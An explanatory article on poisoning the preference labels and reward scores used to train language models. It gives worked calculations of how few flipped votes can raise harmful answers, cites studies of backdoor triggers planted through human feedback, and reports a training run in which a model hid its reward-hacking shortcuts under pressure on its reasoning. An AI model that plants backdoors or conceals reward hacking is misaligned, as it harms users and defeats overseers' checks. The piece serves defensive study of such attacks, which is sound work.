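# Data-Poisoning Attacks on Reward Signals in Preference-Based Language Model Training

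## What is a reward signal, and what does it mean to poison one?

Reward poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone deliberately falsifies the scores that guide a model's training, so that training moves the model toward the attacker's goal. The attack matters for language models because developers use such scores to turn them into assistants. In pretraining, the long first phase, a model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. The resulting model continues text and answers questions only incidentally. Developers then collect judgements of its answers and adjust the model to produce more of the answers that score well. These judgements, which can be scores, ratings or rankings, are the *reward signal*. An *optimizer* is any procedure that changes the model, or the instructions it runs on, to obtain higher scores.

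Paid annotators supply some of the judgements by ranking answers, and users supply others by clicking a thumb up or down. The rest come from software, which may be a *reward model* (a model trained on human choices to give any answer a numerical score), another company's scoring service, or a short program that checks whether a sum is correct. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides training after pretraining into supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, which uses comparisons between answers; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Comparisons dominated this process when ChatGPT appeared and are now one large part of it. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million comparisons and about as many example answers.

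### From one choice to a changed model

InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, illustrates how a piece of feedback is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic form of preference tuning. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The contractors first wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then ranked four to nine model answers to each of a series of prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers. Suppose a customer asked for an explanation of compound interest, and a contractor preferred a short, clear answer to a padded one. That choice becomes a *preference pair*, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label saying which is better. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 such pairs.

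The pairs train the reward model. Most developers start from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden strength and takes the chance that a judge prefers it to be its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the number *e* raised to some score, the chance depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training then looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

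$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer marked as better (the winner), and $y_l$ is the loser. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over those pairs. The reward model, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, gives an answer $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

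Suppose the reward model currently scores the short answer two points above the padded one. The formula then gives an 88 per cent chance that a rater prefers the short answer, and the loss on this pair is only 0.13. If the contractor had marked the padded answer instead, the loss would be 2.13, whether the label was deliberate or a mistake, because the formula has no term for who supplied the label or why. Training would reduce that loss by narrowing the gap between the two scores and eventually reversing their order.

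In the last stage the reward model stands in for the rater. The language model under training now goes by the name *policy*, since the mathematics treats it as a probability distribution over answers. The optimizer changes it so as to achieve

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

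The probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The first term is therefore the average score of the policy's own answers, and $\mathcal{D}$ now supplies only prompts. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally the SFT model from which the policy started. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that reference by averaging, over the policy's answers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized, and the whole second term is the *KL penalty*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few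 high-scoring answers.

The standard optimizer for this objective has been PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method. The policy repeatedly writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable, with a limit on how far each update can change the policy. OpenAI ran PPO on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using a reward model of 6 billion parameters. The contractor who liked the short explanation of compound interest sees none of those answers. The contractor's choice affects them only through a slight shift in the reward model's parameters. Reward models are used because they apply human preferences to answers that nobody ranked, but this also means that a false label can affect answers well beyond the pair it was given to.

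### Other routes from feedback to behaviour

**DPO** (direct preference optimization) does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the known formula for the best policy under the KL-penalised objective so that the score comes from comparing the policy's probabilities with the reference model's. Using that score in the Bradley–Terry loss trains the policy directly on preference pairs, and each update makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Their 2023 experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters.

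**KTO** (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) also works without pairs, training on single answers marked desirable or undesirable, like those rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *KTO* that such data is cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than comparisons. On models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or exceeded DPO's performance.

**GRPO** (group relative policy optimization) compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes normalising these scores within the group as the central step. Developers often combine GRPO with *verifiable rewards*, scores that a program computes by checking, for example, whether an answer is correct or code passes its tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes rule-based rewards for correct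 answers and proper format. These scores don't depend on annotators' preferences, so an attacker would have to tamper with the checker or the reference answers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave GRPO out of their experiments because they consider it robust to preference poisoning under their assumptions. However, the protection seems to come more from the checker than from GRPO itself. DeepSeek-R1's final stage also used GRPO but added preference-based reward models for helpfulness and safety, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), so preference labels could again influence the reward.

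A **prompt optimizer** uses feedback to rewrite a model's instructions, leaving the model's weights unchanged. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which a model answers a batch of queries under a system prompt (standing instructions from the application's designer), a metric scores the answers, and a language model reads the scored batch and writes a new system prompt.

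### What counts as poisoning

AI 100-2, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (NIST, 2025), defines poisoning attacks as those in which "an adversary interferes with a model during its training stage". Inserting malicious training data is called *data poisoning*, and changing the model or the training process is called *model poisoning*. NIST reserves *label flipping* for attackers who can change only the labels, which in a preference pair means reversing which answer is marked as better. NIST lists RLHF among the exposed training stages because developers may deliberately collect its data from many people.

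Reward poisoning is the kind of poisoning in which the attacker falsifies the reward signal. The prompt optimizer fits NIST's wording only loosely, since no weights change, but it is still maximizing a score that someone has corrupted, and Zhao and colleagues call that poisoning as well. Earlier research studied attackers who alter the numerical rewards, actions or transitions of an ordinary reinforcement learning system. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), preference labels differ from these because they are discrete and shape the policy only indirectly, which makes the effect of one false label harder to work out.

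Reward poisoning is often confused with *reward hacking*, which has no attacker. In reward hacking, the policy finds answers that score well without being good, because the score only approximates what the developers wanted. Lambert calls the RLHF reward a proxy objective for this reason, and DeepSeek's developers kept neural reward models out of reasoning tasks after observing that large-scale training led to hacking. The optimizer raises a wrong score in both cases, but the error has a different source. A reward model can be hacked even if every rater answered honestly, whereas a poisoned one may be wrong because it accurately reproduces deliberately false labels. Fitting the reward model more closely to its data could therefore reduce hacking without preventing poisoning.

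*Jailbreaking* happens when a model is in use. NIST defines a jailbreak as a prompting attack meant to get around the restrictions on a model's outputs. It does not change the weights, whereas poisoned training changes the model for everyone who uses it afterwards. A *backdoor* can involve both poisoning and jailbreaking. It is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies dishonest annotators who try to plant a backdoor that removes a model's safety behaviour. Planting the backdoor is poisoning, although typing the trigger later is much like jailbreaking. Reward poisoning does not require a trigger, since an attacker may want the model to change on every prompt.

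Honest disagreement is harder to separate from poisoning because the two can look the same in the data. InstructGPT's contractors had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, yet they agreed with one another only 72.6 per cent of the time. In an earlier summarization project, pairs of researchers agreed 73 per cent of the time. A label that goes against the majority is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. Honest raters' errors can also lean in one direction, as an attacker's do. Lambert, in the preference-data chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists verbosity and flattery among the biases that pass from human choices into models. A label is poisonous if it is intended to move training toward a chosen end, but that intent is not recorded in the dataset.

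### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker is a *score-only attacker*, who can change reported scores or labels but not the prompts, the answers or the model. This could be an annotator who ranks answers to other people's prompts, the operator of an outside scoring service, or an intruder who has taken one over. Zhao and colleagues consider the threat realistic wherever a developer uses an externally hosted reward model or relies on human labelers, and they point out that a reviewer has very little to inspect when given only a number.

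An attacker who also controls the prompts can decide what the feedback is about. Rando and Tramèr assume this kind of annotator because, in the Anthropic dataset they used, the same person wrote the prompt and ranked the two answers. Such an annotator still cannot write the answers or label the ones that the policy generates later, during PPO. Ordinary chatbot users are in a similar position. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) assumes a user who writes prompts and rates answers but cannot insert an answer into the training data. A developer can limit annotators to scoring answers by having someone else write the prompts. Rando and Tramèr mention splitting the work this way to improve robustness, while Lambert lists it as an open question because people may reward answers that flatter them. The split makes long conversations impractical to collect, since the next turn has to wait for a second person.

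A data vendor, or anyone who publishes a preference dataset for others to download, may be able to control whole training examples, including the prompts, answers and scores. Sanderson and colleagues note that developers often obtain such data from third parties and cannot always fully verify it. How much a vendor controls depends on the arrangement. Lambert reports that preference data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative. A buyer who generates those answers can in principle check that they came back unaltered, leaving the vendor control over only the labels and perhaps the prompts.

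Whoever runs the training platform has the most control. A cloud provider or contractor in that position could alter the data, the reward calculation, the code and the finished model. NIST notes that an attacker who controls source code could plant backdoors, particularly when a developer outsources training to a more powerful entity. Such an attacker has many options besides falsifying rewards, and an experiment that assumes this much access provides little evidence about what a single annotator could do.

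An attacker's control is also separate from their knowledge. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about it, with grey-box attackers in between. A dishonest annotator could fall anywhere in this range.

### How experiments report size and success

The *poisoning rate* is the share of training examples that the attacker has corrupted, and it depends on which examples one counts. In the SFT stage of their experiments, Sanderson and colleagues count only the 4,500 examples in which the model refuses a harmful request, out of a training set of 24,500. A 2 per cent rate therefore means 90 corrupted examples, or under 0.4 per cent of the whole set.

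The *attack success rate* is the share of test prompts on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, researchers measure it separately on prompts with and without the trigger. If the rate is high with the trigger and near zero without it, the backdoor works and ordinary testing would probably miss it. Zhao and colleagues instead report the rise in the success rate. They subtract the value at the start from the highest value at any step of the optimization, on the grounds that there is no standard rule for when to stop. When Rando and Tramèr test a reward model on its own, they measure how often it scores the safer of two answers higher, so a successful attack lowers this accuracy.

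## Why can false scores alone change what a model does?

A score-only attacker writes none of the text that a model learns from, so it may seem odd that such an attacker can change what the model writes. The explanation is in the objective from the previous section, the average score minus the KL penalty, which has an exact solution. For each prompt $x$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

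An answer's new probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to obtain DPO.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. If we put this in place of the score in the objective, the reference model cancels, and what remains for each prompt is

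$$\beta\log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y\mid x)\right]$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the maximizer.

The developer chooses the reference model and $\beta$ before this stage of training begins, and the score is the only other input. Someone who controls the score can decide which answers become more probable without knowing the reference model or $\beta$. How much more probable those answers become depends heavily on the reference model.

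### Swapping two scores

Suppose a prompt asks for something harmful, and the reference model gives a harmful answer 5 per cent of the time and refuses the other 95 per cent. Any exact wording is much rarer, but the formula holds for each group as a whole if all the harmful answers share one score and all the refusals share another.

Suppose an honest reward model scores the refusals two points higher, the same gap as in the compound-interest example, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The gap divided by $\beta$ is 4, and $e^4$ is about 55, so training on honest scores divides the odds of a harmful answer by 55. The odds start at 1 to 19 and end at about 1 to 1,037, a probability of roughly 0.1 per cent. If an attacker swaps the two scores but leaves the prompts, answers, starting model and optimizer unchanged, training multiplies the odds by 55 instead, and the harmful answer's probability rises to about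 74 per cent.

The KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Moving the harmful answers from 5 to 74 per cent adds about 0.83 points of penalty but raises the average (false) score by 1.38 points, so the score minus the penalty still rises. If a developer raised $\beta$ to 1, the swapped scores would lift the harmful answers only to 28 per cent, but honest scores would leave them at 0.7 per cent instead of 0.1, because a stronger penalty weakens all feedback, true or false, by the same factor.

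The starting probability matters more. With the gap at 2 and $\beta$ at 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Harmful answers from the reference model | After honest scores | After swapped scores |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 0.002% | 5% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.000002% | 0.005% |

Scores amplify what a model already produces, but they are a poor way to teach it something it hardly ever does. In the last row, the attacker has multiplied the answer's probability by nearly 55, yet the model still almost never gives it. Raising a one-in-a-million answer to an even chance would take a gap of about 6.9 points, which in the Bradley–Terry formula means that raters prefer it by a thousand to one.

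Practical training with PPO is probably more limited still. The formula describes the best policy, but PPO can only move towards it by scoring answers that the policy writes, so a false score has no effect unless the policy writes an answer that receives it. If a policy wrote one answer to each of the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a behaviour that occurs in 5 per cent of answers would appear about 1,550 times, while a one-in-a-million behaviour would most likely not appear at all.

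Sanderson and colleagues provide some evidence on this point from experiments with Llama-3 8B and with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their attacker could flip labels and also place a trigger in the prompts, which a score-only attacker cannot do. They measured how often the final model complied with harmful requests containing the trigger. When supervised fine-tuning was clean, flipping 5 per cent of the reward model's preference pairs had no meaningful effect on the smallest Qwen model after PPO. The researchers then corrupted 2 per cent of the refusal examples used in fine-tuning, which was enough to make a model comply with over 90 per cent of triggered requests. PPO with an unpoisoned reward model brought the rate back to nearly zero, but when 5 per cent of the pairs were flipped, the backdoor was still active after PPO. So the same false labels succeeded only where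 the model already had a strong tendency to misbehave, as the table would lead one to expect.

This account explains DPO less well. Under DPO, flipping 2 per cent of the pairs was enough by itself to produce a 100 per cent attack success rate on the same small model. A likely reason is that DPO trains on the answers in the dataset whether or not the policy would have written them, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the behaviour to appear.

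### Only differences between scores count

Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, because each exponential and $Z(x)$ grow by the same factor, which cancels. The Bradley–Terry loss also contains only the difference between two scores, and GRPO compares each answer with others to the same prompt. An attacker therefore only needs a bad answer to score higher than the alternatives, and marking down the good answers has the same effect as marking up the bad ones.

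Individual preference labels are awkward to check because each one only compares two answers. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often merely better than the rejected one, rather than correct, and sometimes both are wrong. A reviewer who finds a poor answer marked as the winner cannot tell whether the label is suspicious without also reading the rejected answer.

The data also contains little information about how strongly a rater felt. Lambert describes an early Anthropic interface that let raters mark their preference on an eight-point scale, and notes that reward model training still reduced these ratings to a binary signal. A false label in such a dataset counts as much as an honest rater's strongest preference.

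### How many honest votes stand in the way

An intruder in a scoring service can swap two scores directly, while a dishonest annotator has to cast votes that outweigh any honest ones already there.

Take two answers that many raters compare, and let the reward model choose the gap between their scores freely. If $n_A$ raters prefer answer A and $n_B$ prefer answer B, the gap $d$ that makes the recorded votes most probable maximises

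$$n_A\log\sigma(d) + n_B\log\sigma(-d)$$

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives $\sigma(d) = n_A/(n_A+n_B)$, so the fitted gap is $d = \ln(n_A/n_B)$, the logarithm of the ratio of votes.

With 90 votes for a refusal and 10 for a harmful answer, the gap is $\ln 9$, or 2.2. Flipping ten of the honest votes makes it 80 to 20 and reduces the gap to $\ln 4$, or 1.4. The refusal still wins comfortably, and reversing the order would take 41 flips. Now take a rarer kind of request, on which only eight people have voted, 7 to 1 for the refusal. The gap is $\ln 7$, or 1.9, so the reward model is almost as confident as before. Six flips turn the count into 1 to 7 and the gap into $-\ln 7$. (Four would already have changed the sign.)

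The optimizer then magnifies this contrast. Putting the fitted gap into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\left(\frac{n_A}{n_B}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.5$, the starting odds of the harmful answer are multiplied by the square of the vote ratio. If the harmful answer again starts at 5 per cent, flipping ten votes in the well-covered case raises its final probability from 0.06 to 0.3 per cent, a change few people would notice. Flipping six votes in the thinly covered case raises it from 0.1 to 72 per cent.

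Lambert calls real preference data sparse relative to the complexity of what it has to represent, and many prompts receive a single comparison from one person. The vote formula then breaks down, because one vote to none gives an infinite ratio, and the gap keeps growing until something else in the training stops it. Honest raters also disagree more than a 90-to-10 split would suggest. The InstructGPT contractors' agreement rate of 72.6 per cent corresponds to about 84 votes to 16 if the split is the same on every pair, which leaves a smaller margin for an attacker to overcome.

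The calculation exaggerates the danger in one respect. A reward model is a neural network that uses the same parameters for every prompt, so honest votes on common requests also affect its scores on similar rare ones. Thousands of honest votes on ordinary medical questions could weaken the effect of six false votes on an unusual kind of medical question. Measuring how much this protects a real dataset requires theory and experiments, not just vote counting. The effect of honest votes on similar prompts also suggests why attackers use triggers. Honest raters almost never see the trigger, so there are few or no honest votes on prompts that contain it, and the reward model can learn an exception for those prompts while still scoring others correctly.

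### Random mistakes and aimed ones

A few more errors in preference data could do harm, even though developers already train useful models on data that contains many errors.

That is nearly right in the well-covered case. Suppose a tenth of the raters' clicks go to the wrong answer at random. About nine of the 90 votes for the refusal switch sides, and about one of the ten opposing votes switches the other way. The count becomes 82 to 18, and the gap becomes 1.5. Ten deliberate flips left a gap of 1.4, so the attacker gained very little over random error.

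Random and deliberate errors have different effects in the rare case. Random mistakes at the same rate would switch less than one of the eight votes on average. They would reverse the majority in only about one such case in 400, and nobody would have chosen which one. An attacker who can flip six votes can choose to flip them all in the rare case, which is enough to reverse its majority.

Random errors also have a limit that aimed errors lack. If each label switches with probability $\varepsilon$, and a share $p$ of honest raters prefer the refusal, the expected share becomes

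$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, this value stays on the same side of one half as $p$, so random noise on average narrows the gaps between scores without reversing them. The policy ends up closer to the reference model, much as it would with a larger $\beta$. It learns less from the feedback but still changes in the right direction. Aimed errors, by contrast, all push in one direction, so they accumulate.

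Biases that honest raters share accumulate in the same way, but an attacker can choose the direction of the bias and target areas where there is little honest data.

### Why training cannot filter out the lies

A false label has the most effect on training where the reward model is most confidently right. The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss determines how strongly each label changes the gap between two scores, and its size equals the probability that the reward model currently gives to the opposite result. When the refusal leads by two points, another label in its favour has a strength of 0.12, while a label against it has a strength of 0.88, about seven times as much. This weighting is sensible if raters are honest, because a surprising judgement is then more informative than an expected one, but the training procedure does not recognise when a surprising label is false.

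More computation would not reveal the attack, because the votes alone don't show whether anyone changed them. If eight people vote 7 to 1 for a refusal and an attacker flips six of the votes for the refusal, the resulting data are the same as if the eight had sincerely voted 7 to 1 for the harmful answer. Any procedure that receives only the prompt, the answers and the labels must produce the same scores in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a developer needs other information, such as a record of who cast each vote or labels from people the developer trusts.

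The policy is trained on a single number from the reward model for each answer. A score of 2.0 has the same effect on training whether the reward model is corrupted or sound. The KL penalty also applies whether the policy moves towards better answers or worse ones.

### The same effect without an attacker

The optimizer responds to the score regardless of the motive behind it, so a developer's own scoring should also be able to push a model in an unwelcome direction. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example that involved no attack, in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Google analysed an existing small run to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning.

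During training, the model came to use the vocabulary of reward hacking 61 per cent less often, but it did not take fewer shortcuts. Features of its solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

The formula for the best policy can explain this result. Some of the answers that took a shortcut admitted it in the reasoning, and others didn't. Pressure on the reasoning would lower the scores of those that admitted it relative to those that didn't, which would shift probability toward the silent shortcuts. These already occurred at a rate of 11.2 per cent, so the optimizer could amplify them. The rise to 36.4 per cent multiplies their odds by about 4.5, which the formula would give for a score difference of 1.5 times $\beta$, smaller than any in the examples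 above.

The run was not part of a production model, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere. In a similar run, Google hid the reasoning from the scoring, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning is therefore probably why the model in the first run stopped mentioning hacking. The comparison does not show that this pressure caused the 26 per cent rise, since policies often find more shortcuts as training goes on.

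## How can an attacker succeed without access to the model?

In Google's run, the developers' own scoring produced an unwelcome change. An outsider trying to cause such a change would have much less access and information. A dishonest annotator may never learn which company's model the labels will train, let alone the model's weights, the training method, the reward model or the rest of the data.

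Researchers call an attacker without access to the model "black-box", but they define the term differently. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns from rewards, so an attacker may not know the agent, the environment or both. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, call an attacker omniscient if it knows both, white-box if it knows the learner but not the environment, and black-box if it knows neither. Other papers use "white-box" as NIST does, to mean full knowledge. A language model's environment is simpler, since the model receives a prompt, answers it and gets a score. An attacker in that setting mostly lacks knowledge of the reward model and other people's labels.

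### Why the missing knowledge is not essential

With the weights, an attacker could calculate how a false label would change the model. The developer's training run makes that calculation anyway, and applies the result. In one simplified case the attacker could even predict a label's effect without the weights. The two label strengths in the previous section's example, 0.12 and 0.88, add up to one, and such a pair does so for any lead, because $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$. Reversing a label therefore always changes the slope of the loss by the same amount. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* applies this to DPO with a log-linear policy, in which a fixed list of features $\psi$ describes each answer and training adjusts only their weights. A label flip then shifts the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, by

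$$\Delta g = \beta\,\big[\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the honest label preferred. The current parameters do not appear in the formula. They do affect the shift in a real language model, whose features change during training.

PPO, DPO, KTO and GRPO all make high-scoring answers more probable, so the choice of learning algorithm has little effect on the direction in which false feedback changes a model, though it can considerably affect the size of the change. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the same false feedback changed a 7-billion-parameter model much less under DPO than under KTO.

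An annotator can attack the reward model without seeing it, because the developer will train it on the annotator's labels. An intruder in a scoring service can replace the service's output. Not seeing the other training data is a bigger obstacle. Six flips were enough to reverse a 7-to-1 vote in the earlier example, while a 90-to-10 vote took 41. An attacker who cannot see the votes does not know how many labels to flip and may flip too many or too few.

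The developer's training also spreads the false preference to prompts that the attacker never saw. Rando and Tramèr found that their backdoor worked on unfamiliar prompts and topics after PPO, but not after supervised fine-tuning alone on the poisoned data. They suggest that PPO's ability to generalise explains the difference.

The attacker does seem to need to recognise the wanted behaviour in the output, because otherwise the false scores will not favour it consistently. An annotator can read the two answers, and a scoring service receives the text it grades. Someone who could alter the scores without seeing the answers could add noise, but could hardly steer the model toward a chosen behaviour.

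### What knowledge buys

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, measured how much inside knowledge helps an attacker under DPO. They flipped labels in a set of 42,537 preference pairs about harmlessness and, for most tests, also added a trigger to the prompts. They compared an attacker who chose pairs at random with one who chose them using a model already trained on the clean data, which an outside annotator would not have.

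GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned models' answers from 1 to 5. For Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data, the informed attacker reached a score of 3.42 by corrupting 0.5 per cent of the pairs, or about 212. The uninformed attacker, who chose pairs at random, reached only 2.26 with the same share and needed 4 per cent, or about 1,700 pairs, to reach 3.43.

The advantage transferred poorly between models. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22 per cent of their most influential 0.5 per cent of pairs, and Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. An attacker who studied a public model in place of the hidden one might therefore gain little. How much knowledge helps also depends on the training method. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned a reward model, random choice worked about as well as informed choice.

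### Proofs for unknown learners

The theory of attacks without inside knowledge comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, which models the environment as a Markov decision process. The agent sees a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, whose probability depends only on the current state and action. The attacker wants the agent to adopt a target policy $\pi_\dagger$, which prescribes an action for each state.

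Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, considered $L$ learners that enter the same environment one after another, for $T$ steps each. Their attacker starts without knowing the rewards, the transition probabilities or the learning algorithms, but sees every state, action and reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. The average cost of the attack is

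$$\mathrm{Cost}(T,L)=\frac{1}{LT}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\big|r_t^{(l)}-r_t'^{(l)}\big|+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}\big[a_t^{(l)}\neq\pi_\dagger(s_t^{(l)})\big]\Big)$$

so the attacker pays for each change from the true reward $r$ to the false reward $r'$, and pays a further $\lambda$ whenever a learner departs from the target policy.

The proof relies on the learners being good at their job. Each must, with high probability, find a nearly optimal policy within its $T$ steps, and the share of steps it spends on clearly worse actions must shrink toward zero as $T$ grows. There are finitely many states and actions, and every state must have some chance of occurring whatever the learner does. Under these and some technical conditions, with probability at least $1-4p$,

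$$\mathrm{Cost}(T,L)\;\le\;\frac{k_0}{L}\,K\;+\;\big(\|\Delta^*\|_\infty+\lambda+m\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{SubOpt}(T)}{T}$$

$\mathrm{SubOpt}(T)$ bounds the number of clearly worse actions a learner takes, and $\|\Delta^*\|_\infty$ is the largest change to a reward that a fully informed attacker would need. The bound for a fully informed attacker has no $k_0$ term or margin $m$, which appear here because the attacker doesn't know the environment in advance. The attacker learns about it from at most $k_0$ early learners, at a cost of up to $K$ per step. Both $k_0$ and $K$ grow slowly, and the cost of this early stage becomes negligible when $L$ is large enough. The attacker chooses $m$, and a smaller value requires more early learners.

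The guarantee requires many learners. One part of $k_0$ is $8\ln(1/p)$, which is about 37 learners for a guarantee that holds with 96 per cent probability, and the other parts add to that. The bound would therefore mean little for a company that trains a dozen models.

In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) extended the idea to neural-network learners in environments with continuous states. Their attacker knows the possible states and actions and observes each step, but doesn't know the learning algorithm, the network or the environment's rules. It also has little memory or computing power. Xu and Singh assume that in many environments an efficient learner stays close to the best actions for most of training. Formally, the average distance from the best action, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $\delta$ with probability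 at least $1-p$.

Suppose the false rewards leave such an environment learnable and make the target policy the best one. Suppose also that they differ from the true rewards by at most $\Delta$ times the distance between the chosen action and the target action. The theorem then gives

$$\epsilon\le\delta+p,\qquad B=\Delta,\qquad C\le(\delta+p)\,T\,\Delta$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the learner's expected average distance from the target actions, $B$ limits the change to any one reward, and $C$ is the expected total change. The average distance is at most $\delta$ with probability $1-p$ and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most $\delta+p$. Multiplying this by $\Delta$ and by the number of steps gives the limit on $C$. With $\delta=0.05$, $p=0.01$ and $\Delta=3$, the expected total change over 240,000 steps is at most 43,200, or 6 per cent of the total if every reward were changed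 by 3. The total stays small because the attacker has to change the rewards very little once the learner has adopted the target policy.

Xu and Singh assumed that their false rewards left the environment learnable, then checked the results on simulated control tasks, including MountainCar, in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill, and HalfCheetah, a running robot. When $\Delta$ was large enough, the learners' actions came close to the target actions. When it was very small, the learners sometimes behaved much like an unattacked learner. In tests with a fixed budget, learners mostly kept to the target actions after the attacker had used it up, unless the budget was too small.

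### When the environment resists

These theorems give conditions under which an attack succeeds, but don't identify when it must fail. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, determined both for linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a fixed list of features. They call an environment attackable for a target policy if an attacker can make any learner whose average shortfall vanishes over time follow that policy in nearly all of $T$ episodes, at an average attack cost per episode that falls toward zero as $T$ grows.

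The answer depends on one number, the largest margin $\epsilon^*$ for which some reward function satisfies

$$Q'(s,\pi_\dagger(s))\;\ge\;Q'(s,a)+\epsilon^*$$

for every state $s$ that the target policy reaches and every other action $a$. $Q'(s,a)$ is the total reward that the learner would expect from taking action $a$ and continuing from there. The reward function must be linear in the same features, stay within a size limit and leave the rewards of the target actions unchanged. The environment is attackable if and only if $\epsilon^*$ is greater than zero. Otherwise the cost of success keeps growing in proportion to the number of episodes, even when the learner uses a standard algorithm with no defences.

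An environment can resist some attack targets because the learner's features are limited. Suppose a learner can represent an answer's reward only as a straight-line function of its length, and must choose between answers of 100, 200 and 300 words. The reward it assigns to the 200-word answer is always the average of the other two, so no false rewards can make it rate that answer above both of the others. This means $\epsilon^*$ cannot exceed zero, and the environment resists that target. An attacker who wanted the longest answers could still succeed.

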